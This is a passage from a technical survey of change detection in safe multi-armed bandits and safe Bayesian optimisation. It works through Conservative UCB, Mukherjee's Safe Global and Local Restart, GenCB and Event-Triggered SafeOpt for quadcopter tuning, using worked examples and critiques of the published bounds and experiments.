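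Theory also limits what a learner can achieve when safety values change without restriction. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, cite a 2009 proof that no learner can then guarantee that both regret and total violation grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Their own algorithm limits total violation, up to logarithmic factors, to order

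$$\sqrt{T} + V,$$

where $V$ is the total distance of the safety values from a fixed reference over the run. Violation here means depth below the limit, so a trial at 0.30 counts as 0.10.

This guarantee is of little use for a lasting switch. When A falls by 0.30 for 5,000 rounds, $V$ is 1,500, but a learner that never detected the change and always played A would accumulate a violation of only 500. The detector in the example keeps the violation to about 5 because the example assumes that the new means last, so what the learner learns in 56 rounds remains useful. The bound is better suited to small or brief departures from otherwise fixed safety values. The algorithm of Stradi and colleagues also starts by trying all options equally often, which would include C.

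### An option under test becomes unsafe

If B falls from 0.50 to 0.20, a learner that plays only A is unaffected. Forced exploration tries B once every ten rounds, so it takes about 500 rounds to collect the 50 trials that reveal the fall, and it causes a safety violation in each of those trials.

The table compares the two falls at different exploration rates.

| Exploration rate γ | Rounds to detect A's fall | Unsafe trials of A | Rounds to detect B's fall | Unsafe trials of B |
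|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 51 | 50 | 5,000 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 53 | 50 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 56 | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 63 | 50 | 250 | 50 |

Testing B less often spreads the unsafe trials over a longer time. It reduces their number only if the run ends before the alarm.

The learner doesn't know beforehand whether B will rise or fall. If B rises to 0.80, forced exploration cuts the loss from 1,000 to about 230, as calculated earlier. If B falls to 0.20, it costs about 70 in reward and causes 50 unsafe trials. If both are equally likely, forced exploration is worthwhile only if the harm from one unsafe trial is worth less than

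$$\frac{770 - 70}{50} = 14$$

in reward, or what A earns in about 23 rounds. A poor version of a website may well cost less than that, while a crashed drone probably costs far more.

A strict per-trial limit rules out this trade because the learner can never guarantee that its next trial of B will be safe. A cumulative limit, such as the one Mukherjee studies, can allow it.

After the alarm, the safety limit rules out trying B, as it does C. If B later recovers to 0.80, no permitted trial will reveal this. So when options are unlinked, the safe set can shrink with each detected fall but never grow back.

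A safer option can take over part of the testing if it also reflects the change. Lubenia and Banerjee (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design*, consider a system with a cheap motion sensor and a more informative but costly video sensor. Their algorithm keeps a running score of the evidence for a change:

1. It starts with the costly sensor and continues to use it while the score is at least zero.
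2. When the score falls below zero, it changes to the cheap sensor.
3. It returns to the costly sensor when the score recovers or after a set number of cheap observations.

The user can cap the share of rounds before the change that use the costly sensor, and the worst-case average detection delay still stays within a constant of the delay from using that sensor in every round. For a safe learner, the costly sensor would correspond to a risky option and the cheap one to a safer option.

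The result depends on both sensors responding to the change and on knowing how their readings will shift. In the running example, trials of A give no information about B, so they cannot replace trials of B. The cap must also be above zero, so the method does not satisfy a limit that forbids every unsafe trial.

### Why a false alarm costs more

After a false alarm, an ordinary learner has to collect its data again, but it can still try any option. A safe learner also discards the evidence that its options were safe, so it has to return to the baseline and enlarge the safe set again in small steps.

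For example, take six settings in a row, 0.05 apart, with means rising from 0.50 at the baseline to 0.60 at the best setting. Let the slope limit be $L = 1$ and the noise in each trial have a standard deviation of 0.1. The learner may move to the next setting once the lower bound at the current one reaches 0.45. With bounds of two standard errors, and averages equal to the true means, the five steps take

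$$16 + 9 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 37$$

trials. Without a safety limit, the learner could try all six settings in its first six trials. The first step is the slowest because the baseline lies closest to the limit. If the baseline's mean were 0.46, that step alone would take 400 trials.

In most of their hardware experiments with the quadcopter, Holzapfel and colleagues allowed nine flights for each search and only 20 for each run. A false alarm could therefore use up almost half a run. This limits how sensitive the detector should be, even though a more sensitive one leads to fewer unsafe trials after a real switch.

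A restart also relies on the baseline being safe in the new environment. If A were the baseline in the running example, a restart after A's fall would return the learner to A, which is now unsafe.

### When one trial serves both kinds of exploration

Exploring to enlarge the safe set and exploring to detect change often require different trials. To enlarge the safe set, the learner favours settings whose values are uncertain. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that these typically lie on the boundary of the safe set, so their algorithm explores there almost exclusively at first. A change, however, is easiest to detect at a setting whose value the learner already knows well.

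Suppose that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the learner's prediction has a standard deviation of 0.02 at a familiar setting and 0.20 at the edge. If both settings fall by 0.30, one new result at the familiar setting will on average lie

$$\frac{0.30}{\sqrt{0.02^2 + 0.1^2}} \approx 2.9$$

standard deviations below the prediction. At the edge the figure is only 1.3, which is not unusual enough for an alarm. Holzapfel and colleagues point out the same effect in their method: the alarm threshold can be large while the algorithm tries its most uncertain settings, and is much smaller once it stays with the best one.

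A learner that is still enlarging its safe set operates close to the safety limit and is in a poor position to detect a change. In one quadcopter simulation, a change to the drone's inner controller caused a crash in all 50 runs of a SafeOpt version that kept searching. A version that stopped searching after 15 flights and kept its best gains never crashed. But in hardware tests with a larger change, each version crashed in two of ten runs, so stopping the search early does not reliably prevent crashes.

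One trial can serve both purposes if it repeats an edge setting that the learner has already tried several times. The learner can detect a change by comparing the new result with earlier ones, and another good result raises the lower bound, which may bring neighbouring settings into the safe set. The trial also checks a setting where a small fall would break the limit, but if that fall has already happened, the trial itself is unsafe.

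A learner can avoid this problem if it knows that the settings change together. For example, if a switch lowers every setting's value by 0.10, a setting at 0.60 falls to 0.50 and stays safe, while an edge setting at 0.45 falls to 0.35. The learner can detect the fall at the first setting and infer that the second is now unsafe. If settings can change separately, the learner has to try the edge setting to detect a change there.

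In the linear example, trials of B can both reveal a change and enlarge the safe set. When the options are unlinked, another trial of A can reveal a change in A but cannot enlarge the safe set.

Some methods reserve trials for a known option to keep their safety evidence up to date. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a version of SafeOpt that alternates with the standard-of-care policy. The method adds the standard-of-care results to the data it uses to calibrate its safety constraint, and gives older results less weight. Without these trials, all the calibration data could be old by the end of the study.

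A limit can even help detect a change. In self-tuning regulation, the extended algorithm of Madhusudanarao and Singh monitors both the output power and the input that its reference controller computes. After a switch, the old controller may compute an input above the permitted limit, which the algorithm treats as a reason to raise an alarm.

### Violations by time since a switch

Detection delay should make violations more frequent just after a switch. Tomashevskiy (July 2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often a simulated car merging into traffic broke its safety limits at different times after a switch. Traffic density, the speed and aggressiveness of other drivers, and sensor noise all switched at random. Violations were collisions or coming too close to another vehicle.

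The learner was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run reward of each action. It trained for 20,000 steps, and Tomashevskiy averaged ten runs per method. The proposed method forecasts how much driving conditions will change and compares this with changes the learner has safely recovered from before. If the forecast change is larger, the method can penalise risky actions during learning, use a "shield" that replaces them with safer ones, or do both.

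The table gives the share of steps with a violation.

| Method | First 1,000 steps after a switch | 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a switch | Worst 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.9% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
| Penalty only | 5.6% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Shield only | 5.1% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Both | 4.4% | 4.0% | 5.4% |

Using both mechanisms cut violations in the first 1,000 steps by about a third. But the learner without a safety mechanism had almost the same violation rate in the early and late windows, so the figures do not show a dangerous period after a switch.

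This is because the environment switched with probability 0.5 at every step, so each set of conditions lasted two steps on average, and about 500 more switches followed within each 1,000-step window. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the windows therefore do not measure recovery from a single switch. The study also plots violations against the time since the most recent switch, but at this switching rate only about one step in 1,000 comes ten or more steps after the last switch, too few to show a slow recovery. Further tests used slower switching, but even the slowest had about ten switches per 1,000 steps.

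The table is also inconsistent. By the study's definitions, the worst 1,000 steps cannot have a lower violation rate than the average 1,000 steps after a switch, but they do for the penalty alone and the shield alone. This makes the comparison between the mechanisms unreliable. The study does not fully report driving performance, so it is unclear how much reward the learner gave up for the lower violation rates.

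## Detecting switches under a cumulative safety budget

Under a cumulative limit, a learner may risk a bad result while testing for change if its safety budget covers the loss. These tests draw on the same budget as ordinary learning.

### Conservative bandits

Wu and colleagues call problems with this kind of limit conservative bandits. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, adds one check to an ordinary UCB method. In round $t$ it works as follows:

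1. It finds the option $j$ with the highest upper confidence bound.
2. It calculates the budget it would be sure to have after trying $j$:

$$\hat Z_t = \sum_{i\ne 0} N_i\,\ell_i + \ell_j + N_0\,\mu_0 - (1-\alpha)\,t\,\mu_0.$$

3. If $\hat Z_t \ge 0$, it plays $j$. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

Here $N_i$ is the number of times the learner has tried option $i$, and $\ell_i$ is the lower confidence bound on that option's mean. The baseline is option 0, with known mean $\mu_0$. Since no mean is negative, the algorithm never sets a lower bound below zero.

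With a baseline of 0.5 and α = 0.1, the learner has to play the baseline nine times before it can try a new option whose lower bound is 0. It earns 4.5 in those nine rounds, which is exactly 90% of the 5 that the baseline would earn in ten.

Wu and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the algorithm meets the limit in every round and has regret of order

$$\sqrt{KTL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

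where $L$ is a logarithmic factor. The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB, and the second is the price of safety. Each baseline round adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to the margin, so making up a shortfall of $S$ takes $S/(\alpha\mu_0)$ baseline rounds. Halving α therefore doubles the price. A more detailed version of the bound also multiplies the price by the baseline's shortfall from the best option, so the limit costs little if the baseline is nearly optimal.

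A simpler method would play the baseline until the margin covers the most that UCB could lose before starting to learn. This multiplies the worst-case regret by about $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is 20 in the example, whereas Conservative UCB only adds a term. Some such term is unavoidable, because every algorithm that meets the limit has regret of at least order $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$ in some environment, even if the limit applies only to the total at the end of the run.

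If the baseline's mean is also unknown, the learner estimates it from its baseline rounds and uses an upper bound on it in the calculation. This does not change the order of the regret.

In practice, a safety limit often adds more regret than it needs to. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) simulated a version of Conservative UCB that could check the limit exactly. Its regret was almost the same as that of UCB without a limit, while the real algorithm's was much higher. Most of the extra regret therefore came from loose lower bounds, which kept the learner on the baseline for too long.

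### Safe Global Restart and Safe Local Restart

Mukherjee combines this budget with change detection, in an environment where the baseline's mean is unknown and may itself jump. Safe Global Restart (SGR) is for switches that change every option at once, and Safe Local Restart (SLR) is for switches that may change only some of them. Mukherjee defines the budget as

$$\hat Z_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t-1} L_{x_s}(s) + L_j(t) - (1-\alpha)\,t\,U_0(t).$$

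$L_{x_s}(s)$ is the lower bound for the option tried in round $s$, as it stood in that round, and $U_0(t)$ is the current upper bound for the baseline. After $N$ trials, each bound lies

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2\log\big(4\log_2(t+1)/\delta\big)}{N}}$$

from the option's average reward. After a restart, the bounds use only new data.

In each round, SGR plays the most promising option if the budget allows it and the baseline otherwise. It then runs the scan test of Mukherjee and Maillard, which looks for non-overlapping confidence intervals, on every option, including the baseline. With the widths above, an alarm requires

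$$|\hat\mu_{\text{before}} - \hat\mu_{\text{after}}| > \beta_{\text{before}} + \beta_{\text{after}},$$

for some split of the option's history. Suppose that option A falls from 0.60 to 0.30 after 4,500 trials. With δ = 0.01, the test needs about 300 more trials of A. Mukherjee acknowledges that the likelihood-ratio test performs better, and uses the scan test because the aim is to derive bounds for the safe setting. After an alarm, SGR clears all its data and sets the budget to zero.

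SGR uses no forced exploration because any option in use will reveal a global switch, even when the learner has run out of budget and plays only the baseline.

SLR can't rely on this, so it adds a cycle of forced trials at rate γ, like GLR-klUCB's. It makes a forced trial only if the budget is not negative. Otherwise it plays the baseline in that round and skips the test. When it detects a switch, it resets the budget and clears only the data of the option that triggered the alarm.

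### How the budget delays detection

For SLR, Mukherjee gives the detection delay for a switch in option $i$ as at most about

$$\frac{K}{\gamma} + \frac{4}{\gamma}\left(\frac{B}{\Delta_i^2} + \frac{B}{\Delta_0^2} + N_0\right), \qquad N_0 = \frac{1}{\alpha\mu_0}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{B}{\max\{s_j,\; s_0 - s_j\}}.$$

$\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_0$ are the change gaps of the option and the baseline, and $s_j$ is option $j$'s shortfall from the best option. $B$ is $16\log(4\log_2(T/\delta))$, which is about 70 for 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01. $N_0$ bounds the number of baseline rounds needed to keep the budget from running out. Because the formula multiplies $N_0$ by $4/\gamma$ and $N_0$ contains $1/\alpha$, the budget adds a term of order $1/(\alpha\gamma)$ to the delay.

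In the running example, B rises from 0.50 to 0.80 while A stays at 0.60. Add a separate baseline with a constant mean of 0.50, and let α = 0.1 and γ = 0.2. The formula then breaks down, because $\Delta_0$ is zero when the baseline does not change and the delay becomes infinite. Without that term, it gives:

| Risk allowance α | Delay from collecting evidence (rounds) | Delay from the budget (rounds) |
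|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16,000 | 233,000 |
| 0.05 | 16,000 | 467,000 |

Halving α doubles the part of the delay due to the budget. Both figures are far longer than the run, so the formula cannot be used to predict the delay here. The budget would hardly slow the learner down once it had settled on A, because each round of A adds 0.15 to the true margin and each forced trial of B adds 0.05.

The budget does limit testing when the other rounds do not earn enough to pay for it. Suppose that the learner can build up its margin only by playing the baseline, and that a test of option $i$ yields less than the limit requires. The largest share of rounds it can spend on tests is then

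$$\frac{\alpha\mu_0}{\mu_0 - \mu_i}.$$

With a baseline of 0.5 and tests that yield 0.2, this share is one round in six for α = 0.1 and one in twelve for α = 0.05. Collecting 50 trials takes at least 300 rounds in the first case and 600 in the second. Raising γ above this share would not help.

Mukherjee's formula multiplies $1/\alpha$ by $1/\gamma$ to account for forced trials that fall due when the budget is negative. SLR ties these trials to fixed rounds, so the learner then has to wait a whole cycle for the next one. If it instead postponed the trial until the budget was large enough, the baseline rounds and the waiting time for the cycle should add rather than multiply.

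### Regret in proportion to the number of switches

Mukherjee's detailed regret bounds contain three kinds of loss for each switch: finding the best option, detecting the switch, and playing the baseline to restore the budget. SLR's bound also includes $\gamma T$ for the forced trials. In the worst case, for $G$ switches and a lowest baseline mean of $\mu_{\min}$, the bounds are of order

$$GK\sqrt{KT\log T} + \frac{G\log T}{\alpha\mu_{\min}} \quad\text{for SGR},$$

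$$G\sqrt{KT\log T} + \frac{G\log T}{\alpha\mu_{\min}} \quad\text{for SLR}.$$

The safety term is again additive. With $T$ = 8,000, α = 0.7 and a baseline of 0.35, it comes to about 37 per switch if the constant is 1.

The first term is the larger problem because it grows in proportion to $G$. The best methods without a safety limit have regret of order $\sqrt{GKT\log T}$. The table compares the first terms for $K$ = 5 and $T$ = 8,000, again with all constants set to 1.

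| Number of switches | Without a safety limit | SLR | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 1,040 | 1,800 | 9,000 |
| 10 | 1,900 | 6,000 | 30,000 |

With rewards between 0 and 1, no learner can lose more than 8,000 in such a run, so SGR's bound is uninformative for three or more switches.

Mukherjee describes the bounds as comparable to those for unconstrained detection. The GLR-klUCB bound used for comparison also grows in proportion to $G$, because the algorithm uses a constant exploration rate chosen without knowing the number of switches. Besson and colleagues avoid this growth by raising the rate after each restart. Their schedule might help SLR too, but the proof would have to show that the extra trials stay within the safety budget.

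The linear growth has a second cause in the analysis. Mukherjee gets the worst-case bound by setting every gap to $\sqrt{K\log T/T}$, which treats each stretch between switches as if it lasted the whole run. Gaps this small also conflict with the theorems' condition that consecutive switches be at least twice the detection delay apart. For $K$ = 5 and $T$ = 8,000, the gap is 0.075, and the delay formula gives more than 260,000 rounds for SGR and more than 1.5 million for SLR, even without the budget's contribution. The worst-case bounds therefore do not follow from the theorems for a run of this length.

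SGR's extra factor of $K$ also comes partly from the analysis. The bound on its delay depends on the option whose change is hardest to detect, even though an alarm on any one option restarts everything.

Mukherjee also proves a lower bound for a single global switch halfway through the run. It has two cases, of order

$$\frac{K}{\alpha\mu_{\min}} + \frac{\log T}{\alpha\mu_{\min}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{KT} + \frac{\log T}{\alpha\mu_{\min}}.$$

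SGR's upper bound is larger than this lower bound by a factor of $K\sqrt{\log T}$, or about 15 in the example, although the paper calls the lower bound matching. The lower bound covers only one switch, so it does not show that regret must grow in proportion to $G$.

Its $\log T$ term also comes from a choice in the proof. Gopalan and colleagues showed that the loss from detection delay is roughly $\log T$ divided by the change gap. Mukherjee sets this gap to $\alpha\mu_{\min}$, which is how $\alpha$ enters the term. A learner without a safety limit would face the same loss for a change of that size, so the term does not measure how much a safety budget adds to the loss from detection.

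### Whether the learner stays safe after a switch

Mukherjee says that both algorithms satisfy the safety limit but does not prove it. The theorems bound only regret. One lemma deals with the budget directly, but it bounds the number of baseline rounds and covers only a single stationary stretch with valid confidence intervals. After a switch, the intervals mix old and new rewards until the alarm, so the usual safety argument no longer applies.

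A decline in the option in use is less dangerous than it may seem. In the lemma's version of the budget, as in that of Wu and colleagues, an option contributes its number of trials times its current lower bound. Since the number of trials times the average reward is the total reward received, poor rewards reduce the budget as soon as they arrive, whether or not the detector has flagged a change.

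Under Mukherjee's main definition, the budget reacts more slowly, because it credits each round with the lower bound at that time. If A falls from 0.60 to 0.30 and the alarm takes 300 more trials, the budget could overstate A's rewards over those trials by about 90. But by then it has understated A's earlier rewards by about 550 because of the width of the intervals. This slack would probably keep the learner within the limit, although Mukherjee does not make this argument.

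A rise in the baseline is more dangerous, because it raises the reward that the limit requires. Suppose the baseline rises from 0.50 to 0.80 while A stays at 0.60, with α = 0.1. The requirement grows by 0.72 per round instead of 0.45, so each round of A now reduces the true margin by 0.12. SLR has no new data on this rise, because its forced trials cover only the other options and it plays the baseline only when its estimate of the budget is negative. A true margin of 600 would run out after 5,000 rounds, and SLR would then break the limit without detecting it. SGR avoids this problem by assuming that A changes too.

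Adding the baseline to the cycle of forced trials would make such a switch detectable. Baseline trials would be unusually safe, because playing the baseline always adds to the true margin, whatever its current mean.

Three other features weaken the guarantee:

- **The reset to zero.** If the learner has a true surplus at the alarm, the reset only makes it more cautious than necessary. If it has a shortfall, the reset cancels the debt, although the limit applies to the total since round 1. Mukherjee says that a practical version could carry a surplus over, and that the reset makes the analysis simpler.
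- **The first rounds.** Both algorithms start by trying every option once, before they check the budget. If the baseline yields 0.5 and the first option tried yields 0.2, the learner is below the limit after one round. Conservative UCB starts with the baseline.
- **Forced trials.** SLR checks whether it can afford the most promising option, but may then make a forced trial of a worse one.

The formulas in the preprint are also inconsistent. The definition of the budget uses a lower bound for the option the learner is about to try, but the description of SGR uses an upper bound. The upper bound cannot support a guarantee because the trial may turn out worse than the bound. The possible damage is limited, since the next check counts the same trial at its lower bound.

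Under the definition with the lower bound, an option without new data after a restart can never pass the check, because its interval is infinitely wide and its lower bound is minus infinity. Wu and colleagues avoid this by setting negative lower bounds to zero.

The scan test has a more obvious error. For intervals $[L_1, U_1]$ before the split and $[L_2, U_2]$ after it, the pseudocode raises an alarm if

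$$L_1 < U_2 \quad\text{or}\quad U_1 > L_2.$$

At least one of these two inequalities is true for any two intervals of positive width, so the algorithm would restart in every round. Reversing both gives the test described in the text.

### Experiments with a loose limit

Mukherjee's two main simulations each had six options, including the baseline, and a risk allowance of 0.7. Each ran for 8,000 rounds, with a switch after every 2,000. All the means changed at each switch in the first simulation, but only some changed in the second.

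The safe algorithms had about the same regret as GLR-klUCB and Mukherjee and Maillard's method, neither of which has a safety limit, and lower regret than a method that gradually discounts old data. The preprint's abstract says the safe and unconstrained algorithms "perform similarly", and the abstract of Mukherjee's published version says the safe ones "match the performance" of the others.

We can learn little about safety from these results. With α = 0.7, the learner has to earn only 30% of the baseline's reward. The baseline in the second simulation had a constant mean of 0.35, so the requirement was 0.105 per round, and any option with a mean above that added to the margin. Under such a loose limit, the unconstrained methods may also have stayed safe. Mukherjee says that they do not satisfy the limit, but reports only regret, with no count of violations for any algorithm.

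The comparison with Conservative UCB is also doubtful. Mukherjee reports that Conservative UCB always chose the baseline, but this cannot happen under the original rule with α = 0.7 unless the baseline is the best option. Once the algorithm has chosen the baseline in 30% of the rounds, it meets the safety constraint even if every other round gives zero reward, so the original rule would allow exploration.

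Mukherjee replaced that rule with the new budget formula, which counts baseline rounds at their lower bound but calculates the requirement from the upper bound. With δ = 0.01 and a baseline of 0.35, this formula keeps the learner on the baseline for roughly 1,500 rounds before the first exploration, compared with one round under the original rule. The safe algorithms would wait this long at the start and after every restart if they used the formula as printed, but their low regret suggests that the code used a different version.

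A third experiment used film ratings from the MovieLens data set. Mukherjee chose 30 films as options and divided the users into four groups with different favourites. At each of three switches, the simulation moved to a user from another group. SLR had the lowest regret of all the algorithms, including those without a safety limit. Mukherjee attributes this to the films' similar mean ratings, which were also close to the baseline's. A baseline round then adds little regret, so this is an easy case for a safe learner.

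An experiment in the appendix varied α between 0 and 1, with four options and 1,500 rounds. SLR's regret was high when α was close to 0, as the theory predicts. Overall, SLR did worse than GLR-klUCB and better than the method that forgets old data. This is the only experiment with strict limits, and it too measures only regret, so it confirms that strict limits reduce reward but doesn't show that SLR stays within them.

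### Checking the limit against reward received

Another way to keep the budget valid during the detection delay is to count the reward that the learner has actually received. Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, use this idea in GenCB, which can wrap around any ordinary bandit algorithm. It allows a trial in round $t$ if

$$\text{reward received so far} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t,$$

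so the learner would still meet the limit if the trial yielded nothing. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

This guarantee holds with certainty for any sequence of non-negative rewards, so a switch in the other options cannot break it, although Du and colleagues analyse only fixed environments. It requires the baseline's reward to be known and constant, or at least to stay within a known range, so it does not cover Mukherjee's baseline, whose reward jumps. If the range is wide, the learner has to assume the highest possible requirement and explores less.

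GenCB does not need a change detector to stay safe, but it needs one to earn a good reward, because a cumulative limit can allow a very slow response to a switch. Suppose the learner has played A for nearly all of the first 5,000 rounds, with a baseline of 0.50 and α = 0.1, and has built up a surplus of about 750. If A then falls to 0.30, each further round of A uses up 0.15 of the surplus, so the learner could keep playing A for the remaining 5,000 rounds without breaking the limit. It would lose 0.20 per round compared with the baseline, or 1,000 in total.

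Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm, CLUCB2, also counts received reward, but subtracts an allowance for noise because its limit applies to expected reward. If the safety budget rules out the most promising option, CLUCB2 chooses the most promising one that the budget allows, and plays the baseline only if there is none. For a learner that also has to detect switches, this could turn some baseline rounds into useful tests.

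They also study a weaker limit that applies only at regular checkpoints. The less frequent the checkpoints, the less the limit adds to their regret bound. In a switching environment, the weaker limit would give the learner time to detect a change and recover before the next checkpoint, but their analysis does not cover switches.

Wu and colleagues' second algorithm, for adversarial rewards, allows arbitrary changes in the options other than the baseline. It also counts received reward and assumes a known, constant baseline. The safety constraint adds a term of order $1/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$ to its regret bound, instead of $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$. For α = 0.1 and a baseline of 0.5, this factor is 400 instead of 20. They leave open whether the increase is necessary. The bound compares the learner with the best single option over the whole run, so it does not limit dynamic regret.

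Later research on change detection has mostly addressed related problems. Bhatt, Fang and Li (2023), in *Piecewise Stationary Bandits under Risk Criteria*, combine a bandit algorithm with change detection and prove regret bounds when risk criteria, rather than average reward alone, determine which option is best. These criteria change the learner's goal but do not guarantee it a share of a baseline's reward. The modular methods of Huang and colleagues have no safety limit.

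GenCB could in principle supply the limit for such a method. The combination would be safe by construction if the baseline were known and constant. Bounding its dynamic regret would need a new proof, because baseline rounds would interrupt both the learner and its schedule of forced trials.

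## Detecting switches in safe Bayesian optimisation

The quadcopter cannot use a safety budget because its limit applies to every flight. For this case, Holzapfel and colleagues developed Event-Triggered SafeOpt (ETSO). It runs SafeOpt, compares each flight's score with the model's prediction, and returns to the firmware gains when the two differ too much. ETSO makes no forced trials, so it can only detect a switch that changes the score of the gains it is flying.

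### Event-Triggered SafeOpt step by step

1. **Fly the backup.** The first flight uses the backup gains. Scores are negative, with 0 as the ideal. ETSO divides them all by the size of the backup's score, rounded up, which puts the backup at about −1. With the settings used for the quadcopter, the safety limit on this scale is −1.232.
2. **Explore.** For a fixed number of rounds, ETSO chooses gains with the practical variant of SafeOpt.
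3. **Exploit.** After that, it always flies the gains with the highest predicted score in the safe set.
4. **Compare.** After each flight, whether exploring or exploiting, it checks the score against the prediction made beforehand.
5. **Restart after an alarm.** It flies the backup again and recalculates the scale and the limit from the new score. It discards all other data except the result that caused the alarm, and returns to step 2.

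Because of step 5, the limit moves with the backup's performance. If the backup scores −9.6 before a switch, the limit is −12.3 on the original scale. If it scores −13.5 afterwards, the limit becomes −17.2, and a flight scoring −15 changes from unsafe to acceptable. "Safe" therefore means not much worse than the backup would do under present conditions. This definition is reasonable when the new course is simply harder to fly, but it would be a poor one if −12.3 were the score at which the drone hits a wall.

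### The event trigger

The check in step 4 comes from a method without a safety limit, which Brunzema, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) describe in *Event-Triggered Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization*. Their algorithm, ET-GP-UCB, picks the setting with the highest upper confidence bound and treats the function as fixed until a result contradicts the model. It raises an alarm when

$$|y_t - \mu_t(x_t)| \;>\; \sqrt{\rho}\,\sigma_t(x_t) + \bar w.$$

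The first term on the right allows for the model's uncertainty about the function, and the second for measurement noise. As long as nothing changes, each allowance is large enough in all rounds together with probability at least $1-\delta/2$, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ. To cover an unlimited number of rounds, Brunzema and colleagues give each round a share of δ that shrinks with the number of rounds $k$ since the last reset. This leads to

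$$\rho = 2\ln\frac{\pi^2k^2}{3\delta}, \qquad \bar w = \sqrt{\rho}\;\sigma_{\text{noise}}.$$

With δ = 0.1, $\sqrt\rho$ is 2.6 in the first round, 4.0 in the tenth and 5.0 in the hundredth. The noise term therefore keeps growing, and Holzapfel and colleagues were concerned that it could hide changes in later rounds. They scaled the threshold down to

$$\tfrac34\sqrt\rho\,\sigma_t(x_t) + \tfrac14\bar w.$$

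This makes the trigger more sensitive but gives up the guarantee against false alarms.

Take $\sqrt\rho = 4$ and a noise term of 0.06, which is close to the quadcopter's values about ten flights after a reset.

| Gains | Standard deviation σ of the prediction | Full threshold | Scaled threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.165 |
| Little known | 0.30 | 1.26 | 0.915 |

### Exploratory flights are the least sensitive

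If the scores of both sets of gains in the table drop by 0.30, the first will usually raise an alarm on the next flight and the second will not. The second score would have to drop by about 0.9 to raise one, on a scale where the backup scores −1. The second set's standard deviation of 0.30 is an extreme case, close to the 1/3 that the model assigns to gains it has no information about. Most exploratory flights lie between the two rows. But SafeOpt picks the flight with the widest confidence interval, so while exploring it keeps choosing the flights on which a switch is hardest to detect.

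This also weakens the protection at the safety limit. Gains count as safe if their prediction lies at least 2σ above the limit. With $\sqrt\rho = 4$, the alarm only comes when a score lies more than 3σ + 0.015 below the prediction. For gains at the edge of the safe set, a score can therefore fall up to σ + 0.015 below the limit (0.165 if σ is 0.15) without an alarm. The low score still enters the model, which will probably then exclude these gains. But ETSO keeps its old data on all the other gains and continues exploring based on that data. It has no separate alarm for a score below the limit, although one would be easy to add.

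### Judging one result at a time

When ETSO exploits, it repeats the same gains, so the model's uncertainty about them shrinks. A noise term of 0.06 corresponds to a noise standard deviation of 0.015. After nine flights with the same gains, σ is about 0.005, which gives a full threshold of 0.08 and a scaled threshold of 0.03.

Suppose the score of these gains now falls by 0.04. With the scaled threshold, the first flight after the switch raises an alarm about three times in four, but noise alone would also raise one in about one flight in 17 if nothing had changed. The full threshold almost never gives a false alarm, but it detects the drop on the first flight less than 1% of the time. Detection then becomes less likely, because the model moves its prediction towards each new score. After nine flights without an alarm, the gap between prediction and score has halved.

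A test that adds up evidence can avoid this choice. With nine earlier results and a permitted false-alarm probability of 1%, the likelihood-ratio test of Besson and colleagues would detect the drop after about four flights. Brunzema and colleagues suggest future work on triggers that combine evidence from several rounds, mainly to identify slow trends.

Experiments with ET-GP-UCB show how much noise affects the trigger. In one, a function of a single variable changed abruptly after rounds 100 and 200 of 500. When the noise variance was 0.1 and the function's variance was 1, ET-GP-UCB had an average regret of 56. The best competing method, which uses only recent data, had 233, and a method that never discards data had 705. When the noise variance was also 1, ET-GP-UCB still detected the first change reliably but detected the second only about half the time. At that noise level, a result 100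 rounds after a reset raises an alarm only if it differs from its prediction by more than five noise standard deviations.

A test closer to controller tuning used a simulated cart-pole system, in which a cart balances a pole. The friction in the bearing rose by a factor of 2.5 after 100 rounds. ET-GP-UCB again had the lowest regret, while methods that model change as smooth and continual performed poorly with this sudden change.

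ET-GP-UCB raised false alarms when the function did not fit its model. On two standard test functions, it reset several times before anything had changed. The resets did little harm with two variables, but with six they made it perform worse than an algorithm that never resets. Brunzema and colleagues reduced the damage by backtracking. After an alarm, the algorithm goes through its results from newest to oldest and keeps them until one contradicts those already kept. With backtracking, it beat the algorithm that never resets, even before the function changed.

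Backtracking could save a safe learner from having to rebuild its safe set from the backup. But the trigger does not guarantee that all the results kept come from after the switch, so backtracking could also carry old safety evidence into the new environment. ETSO keeps only the result that caused the alarm.

The trigger also depends on a good noise estimate. If a learner keeps re-estimating the noise while it monitors for change, a switch may inflate the estimate, raise the threshold and so go undetected. Brunzema and colleagues recommend estimating the noise from separate data, or learning it in the first rounds after a reset and then fixing it. Holzapfel and colleagues measured the noise on the real drone beforehand.

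ET-GP-UCB has a regret bound for functions that drift continually at a rate between two known limits. The bound does not measure how good the trigger is, because it holds for any rule that resets within a certain range of intervals, including one that resets at random within that range.

### Improvements that ETSO cannot see

Suppose ETSO has settled on gains A, which score −0.70, after trying gains B, which scored −0.85. A switch then raises B to −0.50 and leaves A unchanged, like the hidden switch in the running example. Every flight with A still agrees with its prediction, so there is no alarm. ETSO also has no forced exploration to find the switch, so it loses 0.20 per flight for the rest of the run.

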